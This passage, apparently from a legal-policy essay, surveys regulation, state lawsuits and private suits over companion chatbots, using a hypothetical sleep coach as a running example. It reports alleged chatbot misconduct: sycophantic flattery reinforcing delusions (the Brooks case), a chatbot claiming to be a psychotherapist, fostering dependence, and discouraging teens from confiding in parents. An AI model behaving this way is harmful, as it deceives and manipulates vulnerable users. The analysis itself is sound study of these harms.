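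JURIST's *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks* (2025) reports that the state demanded documents to find out whether the companies had made fraudulent claims, misrepresented their privacy practices or concealed how they use data. Both companies defended their practices, and Character.AI said that its characters are fictional and clearly labelled as entertainment. That defence is relevant to a charge of deception, but it is weaker if the character calls itself a psychologist in the chat. Fourteen months later, Texas sued a different chatbot company, OpenAI.

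Pennsylvania took a more direct route in May 2026, when it sued Character.AI for allegedly breaking the state's medical licensing rules (Michigan Public, *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor*, 2026). A licensing charge lets the state concentrate on who appears to be giving the care, with less need to show what the care did to anyone. For the same reason, it misses most harm through behaviour. A character could break the rules by claiming a medical degree even if its advice is excellent, but the rules would not reach the sleep coach, which claims no degree, or a character that flatters a lonely man all night without claiming one.

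### Personal data

In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, reports that the fine concerned age verification. When the authority first ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, in February 2023, it also warned that an app that affects people's moods could increase the risks to children and the emotionally fragile. But the authority enforces data law, so it had to look for failures in how Luka handled data.

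A company could correct those failures without changing the companion's clinging behaviour. Data law might still affect behaviour indirectly, because long-term memory, one of the features researchers have linked to constant use of companion chatbots, consists of stored personal data. An authority that restricted what a companion may store about its users might weaken some attachments without ruling on whether they were harmful.

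American attorneys general have acted over personal data too. On October 14, 2026, forty of them filed a notice in Character Technologies' bankruptcy. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the company holds private conversations about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, which it might sell along with the business. Several states had begun investigating the company after a 2024 wrongful death suit over a child who had talked to its chatbots, and those states identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law.

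The attorneys general also pointed out that the company had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, so a buyer could reverse the restrictions. A buyer could also reverse any other improvement to a chatbot's conduct that no order or statute required. If the sleep coach's maker introduced a limit on reassurance and then went bankrupt, a new owner who wanted more engagement could quickly remove it.

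### Children and the Kentucky case

Kentucky was the first state to sue a company over harm from a chatbot. It filed against Character Technologies and its two founders on January 8, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* accuses them of unfair, deceptive and dangerous practices.

*Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, reports Kentucky's allegations that the platform had no meaningful age checks or effective filters and exposed children to sexual material and content about drugs. Kentucky also alleges that the technology "induces users into divulging their most private thoughts and emotions". This last allegation is about conduct rather than content, since a child could be drawn into confiding private thoughts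 without seeing any improper material. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) also highlights the allegations about human-like design, and treats the case as a model that other states may follow.

States had good reason to start with children. A twelve-year-old can hardly be expected to foresee becoming dependent on a fictional character, so the element of unfairness that is hardest to prove for adults is nearly proved from the start. Judges and voters also need less persuading. But a case built on age checks and parental consent would not help the sleep coach's user, who is an adult.

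### States that sue over behaviour

A month before Kentucky sued, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies urging stronger safeguards against sycophancy and delusional outputs. The letter was not binding, but it showed that state officials of both parties had come to see excessive agreement with users as a consumer problem.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The state alleges unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, negligence, and a public nuisance. It lists ten practices it says are unfair. Most concern missing warnings, poor testing, unreliable answers, dangerous information, or children's access. Two concern the product's behaviour. One is the use of features that promote compulsive and prolonged use, and the other is a false appearance of human emotion that earns users' trust and keeps them talking.

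The clearest example of harm through behaviour in the Florida suit is the case of Allan Brooks, whose musings about mathematics turned into weeks of delusion. ChatGPT told Brooks that he was close to decoding the nature of the universe and would need the paid version to work out his theory. He upgraded at once. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later reviewed the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its communications and flattered him in 91%. Those percentages are the right kind of evidence for harm through behaviour because they describe the whole course of the conversation. But many of the individual replies were also plainly false, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time could have caught this case. The upgrade is also useful evidence because the subscription fee, though the smallest part of what happened to Brooks, is the easiest injury to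 prove.

Some of Florida's other evidence is weaker than its lawyers suggest. They cite a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no", but an honest chatbot would produce the same ratio if most of the questions deserved a yes. They cite Fang and colleagues' finding that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, without adding that participants chose how long to spend. They also cite Rousmaniere and colleagues for the claim that about half of users have sought psychological support from AI in the past year, but that figure applied to people with an ongoing psychological condition. These problems do less to weaken the example of Brooks, or OpenAI's admission that one version of its GPT-4o model gave "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses.

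To get civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, Florida also has to show that OpenAI acted wilfully. It can do this by showing that the company should have known its conduct was unfair. The state alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing for GPT-4o to one week and that Altman overruled staff who asked for more time.

Counting the violations would be awkward when the wrong is a pattern. Suppose that Florida's law applied to the sleep coach. If the whole course of conduct towards its user were one violation, the maximum penalty would be $10,000. If each reply were a violation, a single week at forty a day would produce

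40 × 7 × $10,000 = $2,800,000.

The first figure would hardly affect a large company, and the second would mean penalizing it 280 times for sentences that were each harmless on their own. Counting each affected user once seems fairer than either. It would also give companies a reason either to find out how many users were affected or to avoid finding out.

Florida wants the court to make OpenAI obey the consumer protection law, stop presenting ChatGPT as safe, and stop collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. On September 28 the state also asked the court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. An order against features that promote compulsive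 use would come closer to the behaviour the state complains of. But a judge would have to specify those features, and a court could not easily enforce an instruction to "be less agreeable".

The Florida Attorney General is running a criminal investigation alongside the civil suit. The investigation began after prosecutors read the chats between ChatGPT and the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It concerns information the chatbot gave him, which is closer to harm through advice than harm through behaviour.

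Other states followed. On June 13, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a coalition had asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics and that the company was cooperating. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts.

The eight states suing OpenAI rely on their consumer protection laws. According to the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026), Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, while pretending to be agreeable and compassionate. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT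 Becomes a Confidant* reports that the states also allege unhealthy emotional dependence, and that Arizona challenges the product's design as well as its marketing.

These suits link behaviour to advice in a way that earlier cases mostly did not. The states argue, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to build trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. This is a shrewd way to plead the case because it gives the states a specific bad message to show a jury and makes the chatbot's manner part of the explanation. But it treats agreeableness mainly as a way of getting users to trust bad advice. The sleep coach gives good advice, so the same argument would show that its user trusted it but not that it abused that trust.

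OpenAI responds that it has built protections for young users that many rivals lack, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It wants rules for the whole industry instead of suits against one company. This argument has some merit, because an order against OpenAI alone would not cover the apps its users might move to. All but one of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, which makes the suits look partisan, although the letter on sycophancy and the filing in the Character.AI bankruptcy both had bipartisan support.

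Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on October 23. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports allegations that the chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September. Dozens of private suits are also under way, and many treat a chatbot's conduct as a product defect.

### The record so far

The table gives the latest reported step in each matter. "Behaviour" means that an authority objected to how a chatbot treats its users over time.

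| Authority and target | What the matter concerns | Legal theory | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy; Luka (Replika) | Data, children | GDPR | €5 million fine, 2025 |
| Texas; Meta AI Studio and Character.AI | Claims, data | Deceptive trade practices | Investigation opened, August 2025 |
| FTC; seven companion chatbot companies | Advertising, safety and data, with no charge | Section 6(b) study | Orders issued, September 2025 |
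| Kentucky; Character.AI | Children, data, behaviour | Unfairness, deception | Suit filed, January 2026 |
| Pennsylvania; Character.AI | Claims | Medical licensing | Suit filed, May 2026 |
| Florida; OpenAI | Claims, children, data, behaviour | Unfairness, deception, negligence and others | Injunction requested, September 2026 |
| FTC; Cox Media Group and two firms (not chatbots) | Claims | Deception | $930,000 settlement, August 2026 |
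| FTC; OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Not disclosed | Unfairness or deception | Investigation confirmed, September 2026 |
| Forty attorneys general; Character.AI | Data, children | Notice in bankruptcy | Filed October 14, 2026 |
| Eight states; OpenAI | Claims, children, advice, behaviour | State consumer protection laws | Suits filed October 14, 2026 |
| Texas; OpenAI | Children, advice, behaviour | State consumer protection law | Suit filed October 23, 2026 |

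The two matters that ended in a fine or a settlement concerned data and claims. Behaviour first appears in the table in 2026, and always alongside issues involving children, false claims or bad advice. Combining them may be good tactics, since a state can lose the argument about behaviour and still win the case. But a state could also win without any judge deciding whether an adult's dependence on a chatbot is a substantial injury.

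None of these targets is a small company selling a coach for sleep or stress. The FDA's letter to WHOOP concerned a wellness product, but the dispute was over a blood pressure estimate. Companies like the sleep coach's maker promise little, sell mainly to adults and have far fewer users than ChatGPT, so they are unattractive targets for enforcement even where their products carry the same risk.

Settlements may change more than judgments do. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The settlement ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. The states had treated compulsive use of a product as a consumer injury. OpenAI might eventually agree to pay and change its product too. But the terms would bind only OpenAI, and if they resembled Meta's, they would protect teenagers first.

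## Lawsuits that treat conduct as defective design

Someone injured by a chatbot can sue the company without waiting for a regulator or an attorney general. The most promising route is product liability, the law that makes companies pay for injuries from defective products. The central question is whether the product's design made it too dangerous, so a claimant could win even if everything the chatbot wrote was true. In the best-known ruling so far, a federal judge in Florida let a claim of this kind against Character.AI go ahead, but the parties settled before a jury heard it.

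### What a claimant has to prove

A design defect is a fault in the plan for a product, so every copy has it. California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending, has two tests for such defects. Under the consumer expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Courts consider how serious and likely the injury was, whether a safer design was feasible, and how much that design would have burdened the company and its other customers. Once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the dangers.

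A claimant can also argue that the company failed to warn users of a danger it knew or should have known about. A negligence claim concerns the company's own conduct, such as launching a product without reasonable testing. All these claims require proof of causation, which usually means showing that the injury would probably not have happened without the defect, missing warning or carelessness.

A rule about false statements works well when harm comes through advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Their lawyers can show a jury that schedule. A lawyer for the sleep coach's user would have only thousands of accurate, friendly replies to show, so the claim would have to be about the design that produced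 them.

### Suing over the sleep coach

Suppose the user develops health anxiety, needs treatment and sues. She would probably need expert witnesses and have to rely on the risk-utility test. California courts reserve the consumer expectation test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Although an ordinary person probably expects a sleep coach not to make its users more anxious, few people know that reassurance can prolong a fear.

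Her lawyers would propose a safer design, in which the coach turns from her heart to her worry after the fifth similar question in an evening. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 users a year become ill under the existing design and that each illness costs $10,000. The yearly harm is

50 × $10,000 = $500,000.

If the safer design prevented half of the $500,000 in annual harm, it would save $250,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 a year to run and hardly affected anyone else, the existing design would fail the test. But if it prevented only one illness in ten, it would save $50,000 a year and the company would probably win. No published trial has measured what fraction of illnesses the safer design would prevent, so each side's experts would have to estimate it.

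Causation would be even harder to prove. Suppose 3% of anxious people become ill in a year without the coach and 5% do with it. The coach then accounts for two of every five illnesses among its anxious users, or 40%. A civil claimant normally has to show that the coach more likely than not caused her illness, so on these figures alone all five users who became ill would lose, although the coach had injured two of them. A claimant would need evidence from her own case, such as logs showing that her questions multiplied before her symptoms got worse, or that her anxiety eased during a week when the service was down.

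A warning claim looks weaker, because she would have to persuade the jury that a warning would have changed what she did.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in 2024. She told a Senate subcommittee that a companion chatbot had engaged her son in sexual role-play, claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist and urged him to "come home" to it (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). No court has tested these allegations at trial. She attached to her testimony the May 2025 ruling in which Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

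The company argued that its app was a service, not a product. Conway acknowledged that courts generally do not treat ideas, images or words as products, but she distinguished the app from what its characters expressed. She allowed the claims to proceed "so far as" they arose from defects in the app. The alleged defects she cited included failing to confirm users' ages, giving users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and programming characters with human mannerisms. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

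Human mannerisms are the most important example for harm through behaviour, because a chatbot shows them only in its words. Conway counted them as design, which left room for claims about flattery or clinging.

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the line between defects in an app and expression within it "illusory", since nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He also thinks product liability should apply only to physical goods. His first objection has some force for the sleep coach, because a safer version would have to respond differently to the user's fifth question. But a court could still assess the coach's memory, its alerts or the lack of any limit without judging anything it says. Physical goods are a natural starting point for product liability, but one design decision in an app can injure many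 people, as it can in a car.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, classifies software as a product and counts medically recognised damage to psychological health as an injury. The sleep coach's user would still have to prove that the product was defective and, unless a court presumed causation, that the defect caused the harm.

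Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker, because she alleged that Google took a substantial part in building its models into Character.AI. Goldman fears that this could make any developer liable for whatever others build on its model. The ruling is narrower, since Conway said that using similar technology that Google had made public would not be enough. If the sleep coach ran on another company's model, the missing limit on reassurance would still be mainly the coach maker's fault.

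Conway allowed the design claims to proceed. The only claim she dismissed outright was for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She found that such claims in Florida typically require offensive physical contact, and that the conduct was directed at the son, not at the mother who was suing.

Character Technologies wanted to appeal the ruling immediately, but federal defendants have no automatic right to do so, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free speech organisation FIRE. The parties later settled on confidential terms. No appeals court ruled on the questions Conway had raised, and her decision does not bind other judges.

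### Raine and the seven suits of November 2025

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT drew him away from his family and gave him information about methods, so their case concerns harm through both behaviour and advice. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

Seven more suits followed in November. Relatives brought four of them after the suicides of Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joseph Ceccanti. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that Shamblin's parents blame an upgrade to OpenAI's GPT-4o model for the mental illness and death of their 23-year-old son. Hannah Madden, Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks brought the other three suits on their own behalf. Florida's lawyers also describe Brooks's mathematical delusions.

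The lawyers in the seven suits asked the court to handle their cases jointly with Raine's. Their memorandum, filed with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in ways that fostered psychological dependency. It lists human mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, pressure to continue the conversation, availability at any hour and a memory that stored intimate details. None of these is a false statement, and several are ordinary selling points of a coaching tool, so a jury would have to decide when a useful feature such as memory becomes dangerous.

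On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request to coordinate the eight original cases and added four later ones, making twelve. In coordination, one judge handles the evidence and legal arguments the cases share, but the cases remain separate. OpenAI supported the request, while Matthew Raine and another claimant opposed it. Raine's case was the oldest of the original eight, so coordination could easily have delayed it. The order also paused all twelve cases until a coordinating judge took over.

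The group of lawsuits has since grown. In July, a California man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on October 14, the day eight states sued OpenAI, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more private suits, which they expect to join the coordinated proceeding.

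Tech Justice Law (2026) describes three such lawsuits. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, alleges that three months of philosophical conversations persuaded him that life was suffering, and that he then took his own life. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who are both recovering, allege that months of manipulation made them psychotic. The Habib case could be an especially clear test of harm through behaviour, since a single pessimistic remark about philosophy is normally harmless. It will also be hard to prove, because the family's lawyers will have to explain why these conversations had an effect that books on the same ideas rarely have.

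None of the suits against OpenAI has yet produced a reported verdict or an appeals court ruling. Claimants may face a wait similar to that in the social media addiction litigation, the nearest comparison, where claimants also treat features that hold people's attention as design defects. According to Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026*, the first test trial in the Los Angeles state court was due to begin in January 2026, more than three years after judges grouped the parallel federal cases together. Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* reports that lawyers there were arguing in August over whether to combine the second and third trials.

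### Free speech

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred Garcia's whole case because users have a right to receive what its chatbots produce. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company's motion cited many cases in which courts rejected claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led minors to kill themselves.

Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", because the company had not explained why words generated by a language model express anything. She drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it hands a decision to an AI tool. Garcia's lawyers had argued that language models have no intentions "in the sense that humans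 do", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

Goldman finds it absurd to doubt that strings of words are speech, and FIRE made a similar argument in a brief. They are probably right, because people read the output for its meaning and a company decides what kind of output its chatbot should favour. Goldman also cites an Illinois ruling that rejected claims against the game platform Roblox, in which the court thought "addictive" was just another word for "engaging".

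A claim could still succeed if a court classified the output as speech, since courts allow some claims over harmful words, such as defamation and fraud. The sleep coach's user has a harder case because her claim concerns true and lawful information. An order to stop sending alerts at midnight would not restrict what the company says, but a judge would rightly examine an order to talk about her worry instead of her heart much more closely, because it would dictate content. Her lawyers would do better to challenge the lack of any limit and let the company choose the wording.

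### Platform immunity, misuse and suicide

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, such as users' posts on a forum. It does not protect those who help create the information, and a chatbot's replies come from the company's own system. Character.AI has a somewhat better argument because users write many of its characters, though its model still composes their messages. Conway's ruling did not settle the issue. The sleep coach's maker would gain little from this defence, since it wrote the instructions and nobody else supplied the replies.

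OpenAI has argued that Raine misused ChatGPT and broke its terms, which required under-18s to have a parent's consent. Misuse generally defeats a product claim only if the company could not have foreseen it. OpenAI has since published an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, which makes such conversations hard to call unforeseeable now, but the estimate came out after Raine's death. The sleep coach's user did nothing that its maker could call misuse, because the product was also a stress coach and she asked it about something that was causing her stress.

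Terms of service protect companies less against claims by children, who can usually cancel their contracts, as Garcia sought to do on her son's behalf. Adults cannot, and their terms may require private arbitration of disputes. Courts are generally reluctant to let a company use its terms to escape liability for a dangerous product, but arbitration could still keep the evidence from the public.

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant had a special duty to prevent it, as a hospital has towards its patients. Garcia conceded that nobody at Character.AI had physical custody of her son. Conway nevertheless found that her allegations supported a duty, because the company had released a product with foreseeable risks that it could control. A jury would still have had to decide whether the chatbot caused his death.

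Foreseeability is also disputed when a user harms others. In a case over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A victim's widow replies that free speech does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The sleep coach's maker could hardly claim that it could not have known about its user's behaviour, because its own records include the forty questions a day.

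### What liability can reach

A lawsuit can compensate an injured person, whereas a fine normally goes to the state. Lawsuits can also uncover evidence through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant records. Claimants can ask for safety tests, warnings from staff and complete chat logs, even from companies that don't have to report to the FDA. In a case about a chatbot's behaviour, the logs may be most of the evidence.

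But the public may never see what discovery turns up. Garcia testified that her lawyers had reviewed her son's last messages, but she could not read them because the company claimed they were trade secrets. Confidential settlements may also leave other users and researchers knowing little more than before, even when settling is the right choice for a grieving family.

Liability gives companies a better reason to look for harm than device law does. In a negligence case, a company gains little from not counting a user's repeated questions, because a jury can consider what the company should have known. But the incentive is slow, since courts award damages only after somebody has been hurt, and a start-up may close before the case reaches trial.

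The prospect of a lawsuit also doesn't help much when the harm is widespread but mild. Zhu and colleagues summarise a post by an isolated user who described about a year of "addiction to ai" and saw a distressing reply as a possible reason to stop. That is a real loss, but there may be no diagnosis, medical bill or death to base a claim on. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the award, and a third of $10,000 would not pay for one expert on health anxiety. A class action could spread the cost across thousands of users, but judges are wary of combining claims when each person's illness may have a different cause. Unless the sleep coach's user became seriously ill, she would probably struggle to find a lawyer.

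## Laws that set duties for how a chatbot behaves

Lawsuits follow injuries, and people whom a chatbot has left only somewhat worse off seldom sue. Since 2025, several American states have instead imposed legal duties on chatbot companies, whether or not the product is a medical device. Some of these laws cover companies that offer therapy, and others cover companion chatbots. The European Union bans certain kinds of manipulation by any AI system. For adults, the American laws mostly require a notice that the chatbot isn't human and a plan for responding to suicidal users. The rules against flattery and encouraging dependence, which come closest to addressing harm through behaviour, mainly protect children.

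### Laws on who may offer therapy

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, bars companies from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, notes and similar work, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself or engage in "therapeutic communication" with clients. Each violation can be fined up to $10,000.

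The act's definition of therapeutic communication includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. That describes the sleep coach's replies better than anything in device law does. But the definition covers only clinical or professional settings, and the act uses it to limit what therapists may hand over to AI, while the coach's maker employs no therapist. The maker would also rely on an exception for publicly available self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. An official could answer that software which talks with a user forty times a day is hardly "material", and that the act defines therapy broadly enough to include services that "improve" mental health. The act's text doesn't settle whether the exception applies.

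On its face, the act would stop an Illinois psychologist from letting Limbic's voice agent hold sessions with patients, even if the psychologist reviewed every session and could take over. Oddly, it might still allow an unsupervised sleep coach as self-help.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars a company from stating or implying that its AI system can provide professional mental health care, and from programming the system to state or imply this. It also bars a company from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. The penalty is up to $15,000 per violation. An exception for self-help products covers advertisements and other statements about them, but not how a company programs them, so the coach's maker would have to argue that it never programmed the coach to diagnose, treat or prevent a disorder.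 That is a good argument if the coach helps people sleep, but a bad one if it has a module on panic disorder.

Both laws suit a chatbot that calls itself a psychotherapist. But a company that chooses its words carefully can probably comply without changing its coaching chatbot's tone, the reassurance it gives or users' dependence on it.

Utah's HB 452, *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (Utah Legislature, 2025), regulates these products instead of banning them. It covers generative chatbots whose conversations resemble those with a licensed therapist, if the company claims that the chatbot can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. A company that makes no such claim can therefore still be covered. Scripted meditations are exempt. Companies must disclose that the chatbot is AI and may not sell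 what users type or use it to target advertising at them. Fines run up to $2,500 per violation. None of these rules limits how a chatbot treats a user over time.

The Utah Legislature's *Mental health chatbots* section lets a company accused of breaking the state's professional licensing rules defend itself by showing that it filed and followed a written safety policy. The policy must explain how the company puts users' mental health ahead of engagement metrics or profit, and describe regular tests to ensure that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist.

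A therapist is the right comparison for the sleep coach, because no therapist would answer the same question forty times a day. A company that ran the test on whole conversations would find this problem. But filing is optional, and a company that sells a sleep aid has little reason to prepare a defence against a charge of practising therapy.

### What counts as a companion

*New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. To qualify, the system must remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition excludes customer service systems, internal business tools, and products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help.

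New York requires the operator of an AI companion to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. The operator must also tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation. A daily penalty is a sensible way to count violations when the wrong is a pattern, but New York applies it only to a missing notice or protocol.

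The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines the chatbots it covers by what they can do. It applies to AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. It exempts customer service and productivity bots, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir users' emotions.

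Operators in California must maintain and publish a protocol for suicide and self-harm, and from July 2027 they must report on it every year. They must tell adults that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and invitations. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

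The sleep coach may fall outside New York's definition of an AI companion because it only answers questions. If its maker improved it by having it ask about the user's worry without prompting, it would come closer to that definition. California's law probably covers the coach already. *The Rest of the West*, a comparison of West Coast laws by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, notes that California's law could cover coaching assistants and general-purpose chatbots even if companionship is not their main function. The law improves on device law because a company can't avoid the duties by making modest claims about its product.

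The duties themselves do very little for the coach's user. She isn't suicidal, so the protocol never applies to her, and she already knows she is talking to software. Neither law restricts flattery, reassurance or dependence in adults. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier draft of the bill included a ban on reward systems that foster addictive engagement and regular independent audits, but legislators removed both before passing it.

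Crisis protocols are still worth having, and some states have widened them. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Connecticut and Rhode Island include threats to other people, while Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders. In Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' simulations, models also gave harmful replies about addiction, anorexia and psychosis, which suggests that a protocol for suicide alone is too narrow. But even a broad protocol applies only when there is a recognisable crisis, and the sleep coach's user may never have one.

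### Rules on flattery and attachment

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that eleven states had chatbot laws by June 2026. Several of the newer laws regulate how a chatbot keeps people talking.

Washington's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors. According to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, a law firm's summary, these include prompting the user to come back for emotional support, praising the user excessively, imitating a romance, acting lonely or abandoned when the user wants to leave, and sending messages designed to promote isolation or emotional dependence. Oregon's law, which takes effect on the same day, bars a chatbot from generating a message that "simulates emotional distress" when a minor wants to end a conversation, according to Morgan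 Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

These rules forbid much of what De Freitas and colleagues recorded when their simulated users said goodbye. An inspector could repeat the audit with accounts registered to teenagers and count the replies that try to make the user feel guilty for leaving. Neither law protects adult users of the same apps in this way. In The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, written when Washington was considering its bill, a privacy advocate proposed extending the ban on manipulation to all users because many adults are vulnerable too.

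New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), goes further. It applies to any generative system that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language, apart from some narrow business tools, so it covers both general assistants and the sleep coach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

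The law lists twelve "unsafe" features, several of which concern behaviour. A chatbot may not flatter the user or be sycophantic, imply that it has a personal relationship with the user, or encourage secrecy and isolation. It also may not raise the user's emotions beyond what a direct response to a prompt requires, or use health and other personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago. Penalties reach $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithms trained on that data.

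The ban protects minors and anyone whose age the company has not checked. A user's word that she is an adult does not count as a check, so an adult could be protected until the company confirmed her age.

If the sleep coach's user were 16, the rules on memory and relationships might well weaken her attachment to the coach. But its accurate answer about palpitations is neither flattery nor sycophancy, so the coach could keep repeating it all evening.

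The law might even obstruct the obvious fix. The coach could count her questions within one evening, but using last night's questions to recognise the pattern would mean using health information from an earlier session. Changing the subject from her heart to her worry might also count as raising her emotions without a prompt. New York's attorney general can issue rules under the law and may be able to clarify that a chatbot can discuss a repeated fear to stop reinforcing it. As written, the law treats memory and talk of feelings mainly as ways to get a child hooked, though both are also ordinary parts of good care.

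California took another approach in September 2026 with SB 1119, which also amends the section of the 2025 law on duties towards minors. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that SB 1119 imposes time limits for minors, requires safety plans and makes operators alert parents to a threat of self-harm. Levy adds that developers must assess a model's risks to children and submit to an independent audit. The risk assessment is the most promising part for harm through behaviour, because nobody has to list every harmful habit in advance. An assessor could examine repeated reassurance, for example, if they thought of it. The time limits would help less, since someone can ask forty short questions very quickly.

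Age is only a rough guide to who needs help, though there are good reasons to protect children first. In Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' simulations, the models tended to do worse with elderly users than with others. No real elderly people took part, so this result is only a reason to investigate further. Still, a law that protects only people under 18 does little for a widower who talks to a companion chatbot every evening.

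### Do reminders work?

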